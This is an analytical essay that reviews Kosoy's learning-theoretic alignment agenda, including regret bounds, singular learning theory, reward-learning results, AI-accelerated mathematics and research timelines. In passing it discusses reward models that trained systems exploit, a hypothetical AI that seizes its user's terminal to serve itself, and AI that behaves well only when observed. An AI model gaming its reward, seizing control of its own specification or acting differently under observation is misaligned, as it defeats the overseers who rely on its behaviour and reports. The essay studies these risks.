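Suppose there are a billion equally weighted parameter settings and only one predicts correctly. A learner that averages their probabilities gives any sequence of observations at least a billionth of the probability that the correct setting gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, above that of the correct setting. If a tenth of the settings predict correctly, the excess is at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. The bound depends only on the share of settings that predict correctly, however many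 settings there are. Simple behaviour tends to have a large share, because many parameters can vary without affecting it. An even prior over parameters can therefore amount to a prior that favours simple behaviour.

Lucius's *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* extends this idea by suggesting that ordinary training is a low-compute approximation to learning with Solomonoff's prior, though it admits that the argument is far from rigorous. A large part of the problem is that training ends with a single parameter setting and doesn't average over all of them.

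The prior also can't include everything that a network can compute. Suppose the task is to report whether the number of 1s in 50 hidden positions of a 100-bit string is odd. A modest network can do this with the right parameters. But a guess that has 49 of the 50 positions right gives the correct answer for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error, but almost no small step reduces the error on this task. Kosoy told Petillo that many such results exist, and that for some tasks no other feasible algorithm would succeed either.

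Networks nevertheless learn from text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that the world has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it divides into parts, and that this property should have a simple mathematical description. She suggests in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn with the frugal universal prior. If so, studying transformers, which anyone can run, might be the quickest way to find that prior.

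Even a full description of the prior wouldn't make a network safe. Regret adds up losses while an agent is learning, but developers usually stop changing a language model's parameters before they release it. They could keep training it during use, but AISI points out that this gives only an average-case bound, which still allows single errors. If an agent makes ten million decisions and loses on average a millionth of what is at stake in each, the bound allows ten decisions that each lose everything at stake. AISI asks whether developers could apply similar training methods to the actions a system is considering, before it takes them.

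### Whether to make language models safer

Kosoy also thinks that improving today's kind of system is the wrong aim, as she said in a 2025 thread on *abramdemski's Shortform*, a collection of short posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski wanted AI companies to have a safer technology to switch to, so that it would be easier for them to take warning signs seriously. His options ranged from small changes to current systems, through a scaled-up version of infra-Bayesianism, to an entirely new theory. He suggested that researchers measure success by taking existing demonstrations of unsafe AI and building a system that does better on several of the same metrics, without tailoring it to them.

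Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the thread, doubted that much of the mathematics would carry over to deep learning. He expected a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism to make language-model agents generalize more cautiously, through a change in how developers fine-tune them or in the software around them. He couldn't see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction, since training on text already produces a model that can pick up patterns from its prompt. He also doubted that learning results for worlds without traps were relevant to building a safe agent. He thought only a general pessimism about uncertainty might carry over.

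Developers can try that kind of pessimism without a theorem. A reward model is a network that predicts how much people will approve of an answer. Suppose five reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score a second answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.74, but training the system on the lowest score favours the second. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this rule in 2023 and found that it made systems less likely to exploit errors in a reward model. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in the same year that combining reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, because all of them may share an error. Infra-Bayesianism has the same weakness, since it guarantees nothing if the truth lies outside the credal set.

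Kosoy replied to Wyeth that she didn't usually think of a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess was still Physicalist Superimitation, her proposal for an AI that works out its user's values and acts on them. She thought researchers needed a theory of agents before they could be confident about which approach was more promising. When Wyeth doubted that anyone could complete such a theory, she explained that it could still have open questions, just as computer scientists understand what computational complexity is although they haven't proved many of its central conjectures.

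In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy doubts language models because a model that learned by imitating people would have to generalize far beyond its training data to serve as a defence system, and nobody knows whether its alignment would survive. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, so the best systems no longer depend on imitation alone. This weakens her claim about what such systems can do, but it doesn't answer her worry about alignment, because the safety of a system that goes beyond human example by pursuing rewards depends on those rewards and what it has learned from them.

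Wyeth agreed with much of this, including that safer language-model agents probably wouldn't work and that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency. But he didn't expect transparent Bayesian methods to soon rival huge opaque networks at tasks like predicting text. Demski replied that Wyeth was overlooking designs close to current ones. In these designs, the system learns a model of the world and plans with it, and developers don't directly reward whole chains of reasoning. Demski called the idea very speculative.

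If nobody can make language-model agents safe, a theory can't be faulted for not helping with them. But Kosoy's position then requires somebody to build a competitive system of another kind and persuade companies to use it. The theory doesn't yet explain how to build such a system, and proving a theorem won't persuade companies to adopt it.

### What Kosoy won't publish

When Wyeth raised the possibility of heuristic versions of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy declined to speculate in public because the subject seemed "exfohazardous", meaning the information could do harm if it spread. Wyeth said this was fair enough but kept the conversation from making meaningful progress.

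She has a similar concern about the theory of deep learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two reasons for not prioritizing it. Academic researchers already devote a lot of attention to it, and a breakthrough could make AI substantially more capable. She writes that alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed to do so and have the discipline to censor themselves when necessary.

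Reluctance to publish improvements makes the theory harder for outsiders to judge. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that infra-Bayesian ideas could noticeably improve present systems. If a researcher who found such an improvement would publish it half the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 18%. If the researcher would publish only 5% of the time, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 29%. Critics therefore can't treat the lack of published applications as strong evidence against the theory, but supporters haven't given anyone a reason to raise the estimate either.

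The policy also conflicts with one of Kosoy's plans for using the theory, to design practical systems by analogy with idealized ones. Such a system has no proof behind it, so the case for it depends heavily on experiments that other people can repeat. Because the theory is public, outsiders can still run their own experiments, as Aryal and colleagues did with their infra-Bayesian bandit agent. But outsiders have to guess which approximations are faithful to the theory, so if their system failed, it would be unclear whether the theory or only their guess was wrong. Kosoy could reduce this problem by giving designs privately to a body like AISI, which could publish their safety test results without publishing how they work.

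### A bridge from ideal models

The dispute over testing also applies to agent foundations, the wider effort to explain mathematically what agents are. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he struggles even to think of an experiment relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he doesn't believe that current models display what he is trying to understand. He compares the field to the theory of computation. People invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers to run them, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they built quantum computers.

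An anonymous critic replied that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic also pointed out that humans and language models are both somewhat agentic. If we can learn nothing about either from a theory of agents, the critic argued, we have little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes like information theory and Turing machines may be worth all the failures.

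Past success rates don't help much here, because nobody knows which research to count. The point about humans and language models is stronger, because it gives theorists a place to look for a test. Altair partly accepted it. He said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims, which he did not yet have after more than three years.

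Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which also studies things that experiments can't reach. He had come to doubt the relevance of idealized models to real systems because researchers had persistently failed to connect the two. Wyeth, who also took part in this debate, offered one connection. According to the discussion under *Agent foundations*, he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the universal distribution without further training, and they apparently are.

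Solomonoff's prior over programs implies a distribution over their outputs, called the universal distribution. The prompt contains the beginning of an output, and the model has to continue it. This is *in-context learning*, or learning from the prompt without any change to the parameters. Wyeth also cited a finding by Peter Bloem that a network predicts text better if its developers first train it on data similar to these outputs. Wyeth called the connection very loose and said he was working on a better example.

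The critics had asked for a successful prediction made in advance, and this is one, so it is too strong to say that nothing connects the theory to deep learning. But many short programs print a repeating pattern such as 010101 forever, and a method that only counts which symbol usually follows which can continue it. The result therefore supports the theory only to the extent that language models beat such simple methods. It also concerns prediction rather than action, and it tests Solomonoff's ideas from the 1960s rather than anything infra-Bayesianism adds to them.

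Even those who think of networks as approximate Bayesians disagree about the prior. Demski doubts that language models approximate Solomonoff's method internally, and thinks of them instead as a prior over circuits updated on data. A prior over circuits favours hypotheses that need little computation, while Solomonoff's favours hypotheses with short descriptions. A program that prints the digits of pi is short, for example, but a network does a fixed amount of computation per symbol, so it can't work out a distant digit in one step. An experiment that distinguished these priors would be direct evidence for or against Kosoy's claim about deep learning.

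### Regret bounds that led to working algorithms

Earlier research on regret has influenced deep learning, although its theorems didn't apply to neural networks. In 2011, John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published AdaGrad, an algorithm for *online convex optimization*. In each round, the learner chooses a point and then sees a bowl-shaped loss function. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed point.

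Duchi and his colleagues derived AdaGrad by looking for step sizes that make the regret bound small. The algorithm divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, where the gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with that parameter. Suppose each appearance of a word produces a gradient of 1. After a million documents, a word that appears in all of them has a sum of 1,000,000, so its steps are a thousandth of the base size. A word that appears in one document in 10,000 has a sum of 100, so its steps are a tenth of the base size. The algorithm therefore adjusts the rare word's parameter 100 times as much each time the word appears.

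The loss of a neural network isn't bowl-shaped, so the bound doesn't cover it. Engineers at Google still used AdaGrad to train large networks the following year. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba then introduced Adam, which replaces the sum with a running average so that the steps don't keep shrinking, and also smooths the gradients. Adam became one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Their paper included a proof that Adam's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, at least for bowl-shaped losses.

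The proof that Adam converges was wrong. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar gave a counterexample in which the learner chooses a number x between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x in one round and −x in each of the next two, in a repeating cycle. The losses over a cycle add up to x, so the best choice is −1. But Adam divides each gradient by the recent average size of gradients, which is large just after a large gradient. With settings that give older gradients little weight, the gradient of 3 moves x down by about 1.05 step sizes, while the two gradients of −1 together move it up by about 1.73. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst choice, where it loses 2 more per cycle than it would at x = −1. They also proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a problem on which Adam fails in this way.

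Most engineers carried on using Adam, because their networks trained well.

Something similar happened with game-playing programs. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed searching a game tree by treating each position as a bandit problem, with the possible moves as arms. The program picks the move with the highest sum of its average result and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. After the program has examined a position 100 times, the standard formula gives a bonus of 0.32 to a move tried 90 times and 0.96 to one tried 10 times. This kind of tree search greatly improved computer Go, and AlphaGo combined it with neural networks to beat a world-class player in 2016.

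Bandit theory assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but in a game tree, the results of a move change as the program learns more about the replies to it. Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu argued that the original convergence proof was incomplete for this reason, and proved a result for a different form of bonus. Strong play also does not imply good behaviour in the worst case. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses tree search, in more than 97% of games, mainly by causing it to blunder.

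These cases are good evidence that mathematics about simple problems can produce ideas that work on complicated ones, even where the theorems' conditions don't hold. But in each case, as with deep Q-learning, the theorems' guarantees no longer applied, and engineers relied on training curves and game results. Those wouldn't expose an AI that behaves well only when it is observed.

The precedents also differ from Kosoy's work in how easily engineers could try them. AdaGrad stores one extra number for each parameter, and the search rule takes a few lines of code, so engineers could try both immediately. Nobody knows how to run the agenda's algorithms efficiently except in special cases. All three earlier methods also made AI more capable, so their history supports Kosoy's fear of how the theory might be used as well as hopes for it.

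### Theories that start from trained networks

Some researchers think that a theory of deep learning has to start from something other than classical learning theory, the tradition Kosoy works in. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that this tradition makes the wrong assumptions, takes the wrong limits and aims for the wrong objectives. It predicts that a useful replacement will build on *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

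The central quantity in singular learning theory is the *learning coefficient*, λ, which is small when many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest nL + λ ln n, where L is the average loss. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 50, and an accurate one has λ = 150 but an average loss 0.01 lower. After 10,000 examples, the difference in loss favours the accurate solution by 100, but the difference in λ favours the crude one by 100 × 9.2 = 920, so the learner favours the crude one. After a million examples, those figures are 10,000 and about 1,400, so it favours the accurate one. The switch happens at around 117,000 examples.

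The formula bears on Kosoy's argument that nobody can extrapolate safely without a theory, because it predicts a sudden change that earlier measurements of the loss wouldn't reveal. But it describes a Bayesian learner, and researchers still have to show how far it holds for gradient descent. The experiments so far are small. In 2025, Garrett Baker and colleagues measured how the parts of a three-million-parameter language model respond to slight changes in the training data, and used the responses to separate parts with different functions. AISI lists as an open question whether such measures can predict when a model's capability or honesty will change. Kosoy acknowledged to Petillo that researchers in singular learning theory work much more closely with experimenters than she does.

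Joar Skalse's programme starts from the rewards that developers give to AI systems. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks when a reward function learned from people is accurate enough to optimize. The numerical difference between the learned rewards and the true ones is a poor guide. Doubling every reward makes this difference large but leaves the best policy the same, while changing a reward from 0.001 to −0.001 makes it tiny but reverses the preference. Skalse and colleagues developed a measure that avoids both problems and bounds regret.

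One result from this programme applies directly to how companies train language models. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to a worthless answer that makes up one in 1,000 of its test examples. It scores every other answer correctly, and the best of them gets 0.9. Its average error is only 0.001, but a system trained to maximize the score gives the worthless answer every time, when it could have given one worth 0.9. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that, under realistic conditions, a low average error does not rule out such failures, even with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

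Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that when an AI infers a person's goals from behaviour, very mild mistakes in its model of how people act can cause very large errors in the inferred goals. This may also be a problem for Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation, which relies on that kind of inference. Kosoy's version uses information about the computation a person is running as well as their actions, but nobody has shown that this makes it less sensitive to such mistakes.

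Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could be ready in one to three years. His task is narrower than Kosoy's, and he concedes that his work doesn't help with inner alignment. His theory also doesn't cover agents whose hypotheses leave out the world they are actually in. Singular learning theory describes which solutions a learner favours, but it doesn't yet explain which ones are safe. So neither programme could simply replace Kosoy's, though researchers can already check results from both against the methods companies use.

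AISI's research area on learning theory includes questions from all three programmes. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced AI, so that proofs apply to real systems and not to stand-ins like Solomonoff's ideal learner. It cites Kosoy's candidate languages for a frugal prior and asks for one in which planning and Bayesian regret are both feasible to compute. It also asks for a performance bound for agents that can run programs internally, which is close to Kosoy's idea of metacognitive agents. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on either question.

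## The objection that the theory will arrive too late

Even a theory that fitted neural networks would be of little use if it arrived after somebody had built dangerous AI. Kosoy writes in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that the main way her plan can fail is for other people's less careful research to produce unaligned AI before a defence system is ready. She adds that the theory still has "a long way to go".

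### Two researchers

CORAL's team consists of Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy also directs AI research at ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and is doing a PhD on the same work at the Technion in Israel. As a rough measure of the pace, the list of posts by Kosoy includes three papers from the 26 months after the April 2023 status report. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she called the progress "pretty good so far" for the hours worked, and planned to speed it up considerably by recruiting more researchers.

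She has tried hard to recruit them. Between March 2022 and February 2025, she advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism, a job for a mathematician, a prize with a fast track into research, and a stream in the MATS training programme, and asked who would want to join a mentorship programme. She also hoped to bring interns to Israel, but when she spoke to Petillo, the war there had delayed this. Some of these efforts may have produced collaborators, but the core team still has two members.

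Kosoy writes in her undated funding proposal that the group spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from ARIA, a British government research funder, and from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. She asks for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, but the proposal raised nothing on the funding site Manifund. One failed appeal doesn't show that funders have lost interest, since five sources had paid for the existing work. Money also may not be the main obstacle, since the first two risks Kosoy lists are failing to find a suitable researcher and hiring one who isn't skilled enough.

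### A simple model of the wait

Suppose the rest of the theory needs W researcher-years. If n people work on it and better tools multiply each person's speed by s, they finish in W/(n × s) years. If W = 200, five people would take 40 years at today's speed and 4 years at ten times that speed. The present team of two would take 100 years at today's speed.

These inputs are only illustrations, because nobody has estimated W. Kosoy's judgement in 2023 that most of the work lay ahead hardly narrows the range. If she and her collaborators had put in about ten researcher-years by then, her judgement implies only that the whole theory takes more than 20, which could mean 25 or 2,000.

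The model is still useful for working out what has to be true for the theory to arrive in time. If W is 200, the table shows how many times faster than today each person would have to work:

| Time available | 2 researchers | 5 researchers | 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 | 8 | no speed-up needed |
| 10 years | 10 | 4 | no speed-up needed |
| 25 years | 4 | 1.6 | no speed-up needed |

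CORAL spends roughly $200,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, 200 researcher-years would cost $40 million, which is a lot for a group of two but not for a government.

### How much time there is

Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human existence was realistically still decades away, and that forecasts of ten years or less seemed a little extreme. Her estimate is more than two years old, since she also mentions in the interview a forthcoming paper on bandits, which she published in May 2024.

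In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, she writes that people seem to have several key algorithmic properties that AI lacked at the time, and she thinks AI will probably need qualitative advances to acquire them. She therefore has longer timelines than either Christiano or Yudkowsky, which is one reason she is more optimistic than Yudkowsky. But she deliberately doesn't name the properties, so outsiders can't check how many of them newer systems have acquired. She also expects each advance to bring a spurt of progress. Even if her estimate is right, the last few advances could come close together and leave little time to react.

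MIRI planned for AI to arrive sooner when it turned from theory to outreach and policy. In the table, five researchers need only modest help if they have 25 years, but they would have to work eight times as fast if they had only five. An organisation that expects the shorter period has good reason to try to delay AI instead. Kosoy nevertheless names MIRI among the funders in CORAL's proposal, which suggests that MIRI still sees some value in her work.

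Kosoy also plans for having less time than she expects. In a comment on CORAL's behalf, she considers what the group should do if other projects are about to create unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

### Whether more people would help

The simple model assumes that ten people do ten times as much as one. Nate Soares doubts this for alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, he considers the hope that many more researchers will join once misaligned AI exists. He replies that this hope assumes alignment needs little *serial* research, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before. He gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of achievements that are hard to reach without serial research.

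Suppose that 20 of the 200 researcher-years have to happen in sequence and researchers can split the other 180 among themselves. Five researchers then need 20 + 180/5 = 56 years, and 50 researchers need 20 + 180/50 = 23.6 years. Hiring ten times as many people cuts the wait by a little more than half, and no amount of hiring brings it below 20 years.

Kosoy's answer to Soares is that her agenda has many problems ready for people to work on in parallel. The projects she described to Petillo support this, since none had to wait for the others. While she studied bandits, Gergely Szucs was using infra-Bayesian physicalism to develop a new interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Scott Garrabrant was working on a new kind of imprecise probability. Caspar Oesterheld and Abram Demski had recently written about guarantees for agents that make decisions using something like a prediction market.

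But the parts that matter most for safety depend on one another. Proving that an AI serves its user requires a definition of what makes a person the user, and that definition relies on a measure of agency that doesn't yet exist in the physicalist setting. Researchers also need a frugal universal prior before they can realistically estimate how much data an AI needs to learn human values. Kosoy is probably right that the agenda could use many more people than it has, but Soares could still be right that the last people added wouldn't make it finish much sooner.

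Training new researchers also takes time from the existing ones. It is one of the three goals in Kosoy's proposal, alongside hiring and writing papers. MATS, a larger organisation, shares the work through her stream, *Agent foundations*. UK AISI could help more by listing learning theory among its research areas, because mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without first spending months with Kosoy.

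### Proofs by the hundred

AI might shorten the wait if hiring can't shorten it enough. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results and which it attributes to an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented only ten results.

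Some of the claims are close to what the agenda needs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Kosoy wants broadly similar results about planning around traps. If a model can settle such questions in hours, theorists could soon spend very little time on proofs.

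The manuscripts still need checking. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but they include only the errors that people found almost immediately. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the results. Michael Rabin's proof about encryption is convincing partly because other people can follow it, which isn't true of some of these papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a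 journal editor.

If an expert needs two weeks to check a paper, 722 papers take 1,444 weeks, or nearly 28 years of work. For a small field, that much checking could cancel out most of the benefit. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The agenda has few such experts. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a critical essay on alignment research, says that very few people understand the assumptions behind Kosoy's proposals for an aligned AI well enough to question them.

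Formal verification could remove much of this burden. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, OpenAI says the model took 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to formalize and verify it. If those proportions held for learning theory, checking the steps of a proof would take much less time than finding them.

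### Choosing the definitions

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people intend. Suppose a theorem says that an AI will serve its user, and defines the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* points out that the AI could seize the terminal and so become its own user. The AI would then serve itself even if the proof had no errors.

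Several steps in Physicalist Superimitation lack definitions, so writing them is a large part of the remaining work. AI companies also find this kind of work the hardest to train models for. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains that training depends on reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Work on automating alignment research has begun where feedback exists. For example, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could train models to be less deceptive or less prone to flattery, and chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure many such failures.

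Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, which suggests that the gap is narrowing. The largest component compares a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with those of human experts. The other two components test whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and whether it can reason about decisions involving predictors or near copies of itself. The best model scored 73.6 in August 2026, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because experts disagree about some of the arguments.

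One model answered 98% of the decision questions correctly. These questions closely resemble the Newcomb-like problems that infra-Bayesianism addresses, so models can already reason well about some of the agenda's subject matter. However, the questions have known answers, and the index measures only how well models judge arguments written by others. A model could do well on both and still be unable to invent a good definition of a user.

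Fast proofs would also make it easier to choose definitions. For example, Kosoy's first conjecture about inferring a utility function from behaviour turned out to be false. A model that could find such an error in three hours would let her discard a bad definition the same day, though she would still have to recognise a good one.

The share of work that AI can't accelerate limits the overall speed-up. Suppose AI makes three quarters of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The work then takes 0.25 + 0.75/100 = 0.2575 of the original time, so s is about 3.9 and five researchers finish in about 10 years instead of 40. Making the proofs a thousand times faster hardly changes this. To reach s = 10, AI has to speed up more than 90% of the work, almost certainly including some of the definitions.

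### When AI speeds up both sides

AI that helps theorists can also help the people building more powerful AI. Suppose the theory is 40 years away at today's speed and dangerous AI is 20 years away. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, the theory takes four years and dangerous AI takes two, so the theory still comes too late. It arrives first only if AI speeds up the theory more than twice as much as it speeds up progress towards dangerous AI. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about safety work in general, arguing that a major factor is how early AI can do this work relative to when it becomes able to do high-risk things.

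Kosoy told Petillo that theorists aren't short of data, because algorithms are mathematical objects that people can study without experiments. A theorist with a good proof-writing model doesn't have to wait for training runs, as developers of new AI systems do. But she also wrote in *Critical review* that it may be much easier to specify objectives formally in AI research than in alignment research. Developers could then produce more training data for models that improve AI than for models that make it safe. Both points seem right, and they suggest that AI will help the agenda a great deal with proofs but much less with definitions.

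The period in which AI is helpful but not yet dangerous may also be short. A commenter on *Critical review* expects AI to improve gradually until it can do research by itself, and thinks it could then become superintelligent within months. Five researchers working at ten times their normal speed would do only 25 researcher-years of work in six months, and would have to work at 80 times their normal speed to do 200.

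The prospect of a speed-up affects what theorists should do now. Suppose research becomes ten times faster in five years, and this applies to all of the work. Five researchers who start today will have finished 25 of the 200 researcher-years of work by then, and the remaining 175 will take them another 3.5 years, for a total of 8.5. If they waited for the speed-up before starting, they would finish in nine years. Five years of human effort would therefore complete the theory only six months sooner.

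The result is very different if some of the work gets no speed-up. Suppose 50 of the 200 researcher-years go into definitions, which AI doesn't accelerate. Researchers who start on definitions now complete half of them in the next five years. They then need five more years for the other half and three for the proofs, so they finish after 13 years. Researchers who wait five years before starting finish after 18. Early work on definitions therefore saves the full five years, but proving a theorem early saves almost nothing if a future model could prove it in an afternoon. On this reasoning, Kosoy and Appel should spend more of their time on the undefined steps of Physicalist Superimitation and less on improving the constants in regret bounds, unless the bounds help them decide which definitions are right.

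### What a pause would buy

Kosoy sees regulation and theory as complementary. She told Petillo that if governments succeed in delaying dangerous AI, this only provides more time, and the question is what people will do with it.

The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026 help the agenda only if they lead to a delay long enough for its researchers to make useful progress. Five people working at today's speed would complete 1.25 researcher-years of work during a three-month pause, or about 0.6% of the work in the example. Even in a ten-year moratorium, they would complete only a quarter of it. A longer delay would also allow time to train more people, but Kosoy's experience since 2022 suggests that training them is slow.

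A pause would help theorists far more if it came after AI had become useful to them. If existing models let five researchers work ten times as fast, they could do 50 researcher-years of work during a one-year pause. The pause would have to stop developers from training new systems while letting theorists use existing ones. It would also have to bind every leading developer, because otherwise the fastest company still training new systems would determine how much time theorists gain.

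### If the theory is never finished

In the comment where Kosoy plans for having less time, she also says what an incomplete theory would allow CORAL to do. She was replying to *The hard core of alignment*. That post expressed the hope that she and Appel wouldn't decide by themselves that they had specified alignment properly and then build a superintelligence. The proposal was computational superimitation, from the same line of work as Physicalist Superimitation. She answered that she does hope somebody will build such a system, but only once the theory is much more developed. Theorists would first have to reduce the theory's assumptions to a simple core, connect them with other sciences, and then test scaled-down models with interpretability tools based on the theory.

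She added that CORAL would go ahead only when it was no longer feasible to wait for stronger evidence, because unaligned superintelligence was about to emerge elsewhere and the other projects refused to pause. CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to itself. Without one, it wouldn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she thinks would never come.

These conditions do not allow CORAL to build anything from a half-finished theory, however urgent the situation. There would also be strong pressure to relax them, since people who believe a rival is about to cause a catastrophe may accept weaker evidence for their own design. A partial theory could then do harm by making an untested system look better supported than it is.

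An unfinished theory would be most useful to others. Its precise definitions and list of open problems would give future AI systems something to work on, even if Kosoy and Appel had proved few of the theorems.

The theory could also help with the shortage of time. Kosoy told Petillo that she hopes it will produce stronger arguments that AI is dangerous, or show that everyone can relax. A company that sees a model generalize in an unintended way can now promise to fix it. If a theorem showed that nearly all learning systems go wrong in that way, and experimenters saw it happen in real ones, that promise would be much harder to believe. Governments would then have a better reason to delay dangerous AI while theorists finished the rest of the theory. The agenda hasn't yet produced such a theorem.

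## Results that would show the agenda is paying off

We learn more from a result if the agenda's proponents named it as a target beforehand and couldn't have reached it just by weakening a definition. The result should also have been unlikely if the critics are right, and it should bear on safety.

The agenda does fairly well at naming targets. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed the computational difficulty of learning in imprecise bandits as an open question, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) answered it for some cases. At the end of 2023, ALTER, the organisation where Kosoy directs AI research, reported a tentative plan to work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, possibly using decision-estimation coefficients. Appel and Kosoy published such bounds in 2025.

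Weak definitions are harder to guard against. For example, a definition might require only that an algorithm be fast and that its average regret go to zero. A slow algorithm can meet this definition by acting at random until it has so much data that its long calculation counts as fast by comparison. If the calculation takes 2^60 steps, the algorithm learns nothing for about 10^18 rounds. Kosoy and Pathak rule this out by requiring regret after T rounds to stay below T^p times a fixed power of the problem's size, with p less than 1.

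One more regret bound in a new toy setting would be weak evidence for the agenda, because its critics expect such bounds too. Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks theorists will prove them only for algorithms too simple to matter. Suppose someone gives the agenda a 20% chance of helping to align AI, and thinks a new bound has a 90% chance of appearing if the agenda will help and an 80% chance if it won't. The bound should raise their 20% only to 22%. A result with a 40% chance of appearing if the agenda will help and a 5% chance if it won't should raise it to 67%.

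For Kosoy, part of the main significance of her thesis on bandits is the confidence it gives that infra-Bayesianism is viable. That was reasonable for the first explicit rates, since they might have been impossible to get. Later bounds are weaker evidence, and AI is making them easier to produce. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved by themselves that regret in their problem over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

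The argument connecting a result to safety can also be long. A reader of Kosoy's announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning* asked why the paper should be more than a mathematical curiosity to somebody trying to align superintelligence. Kosoy replied that without strong guarantees about how an AI generalizes, designers can't know it will infer the intended goal from its training data. She thinks a formal definition of a person's values will probably need similar guarantees. She conjectures that the missing ingredient is compositionality, and she chose prediction without randomness as an easy place to start. Each step is plausible, but getting from a bound on wrong predictions to a safe AI takes several uncertain ones.

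Kosoy's funding proposal for CORAL sets three priorities, all further along this chain: compositional learning, metacognitive agents and situations with several agents. The table lists seven possible milestones, including these three, in rough order of difficulty.

| Milestone | Objection it would help answer | Latest known position | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for imprecise bandits | Too idealized | Partly reached in October 2026 | They exist only for special cases that rarely arise |
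| Infra-Bayesian bounds beyond small tables of states | Too idealized | Bounds for small tables, without fast algorithms | Every bound still grows with the number of states |
| A workable notion of learning with traps | Too idealized | Partial proposals | No feasible algorithm meets a standard worth having |
| A compositional language for hypotheses | Too idealized, and disconnected from deep learning | Candidate languages | Every language rich enough for the real world makes planning or learning infeasible |
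| Guarantees for agents without a shared design | Too idealized | Straightforward only in purely competitive games | Good outcomes always require coordinated designs |
| A confirmed prediction about trained networks | Disconnected from deep learning | In 2025, nobody could state the guarantee to test | Experiments contradict it, or rival theories predict the same |
| A complete theorem for one alignment protocol | Too idealized and, if it comes soon, too slow | Some theorems, with assumptions that are hard to check | The protocol stays informal, or people can test its assumptions only by running the AI |

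### Bandits and larger worlds

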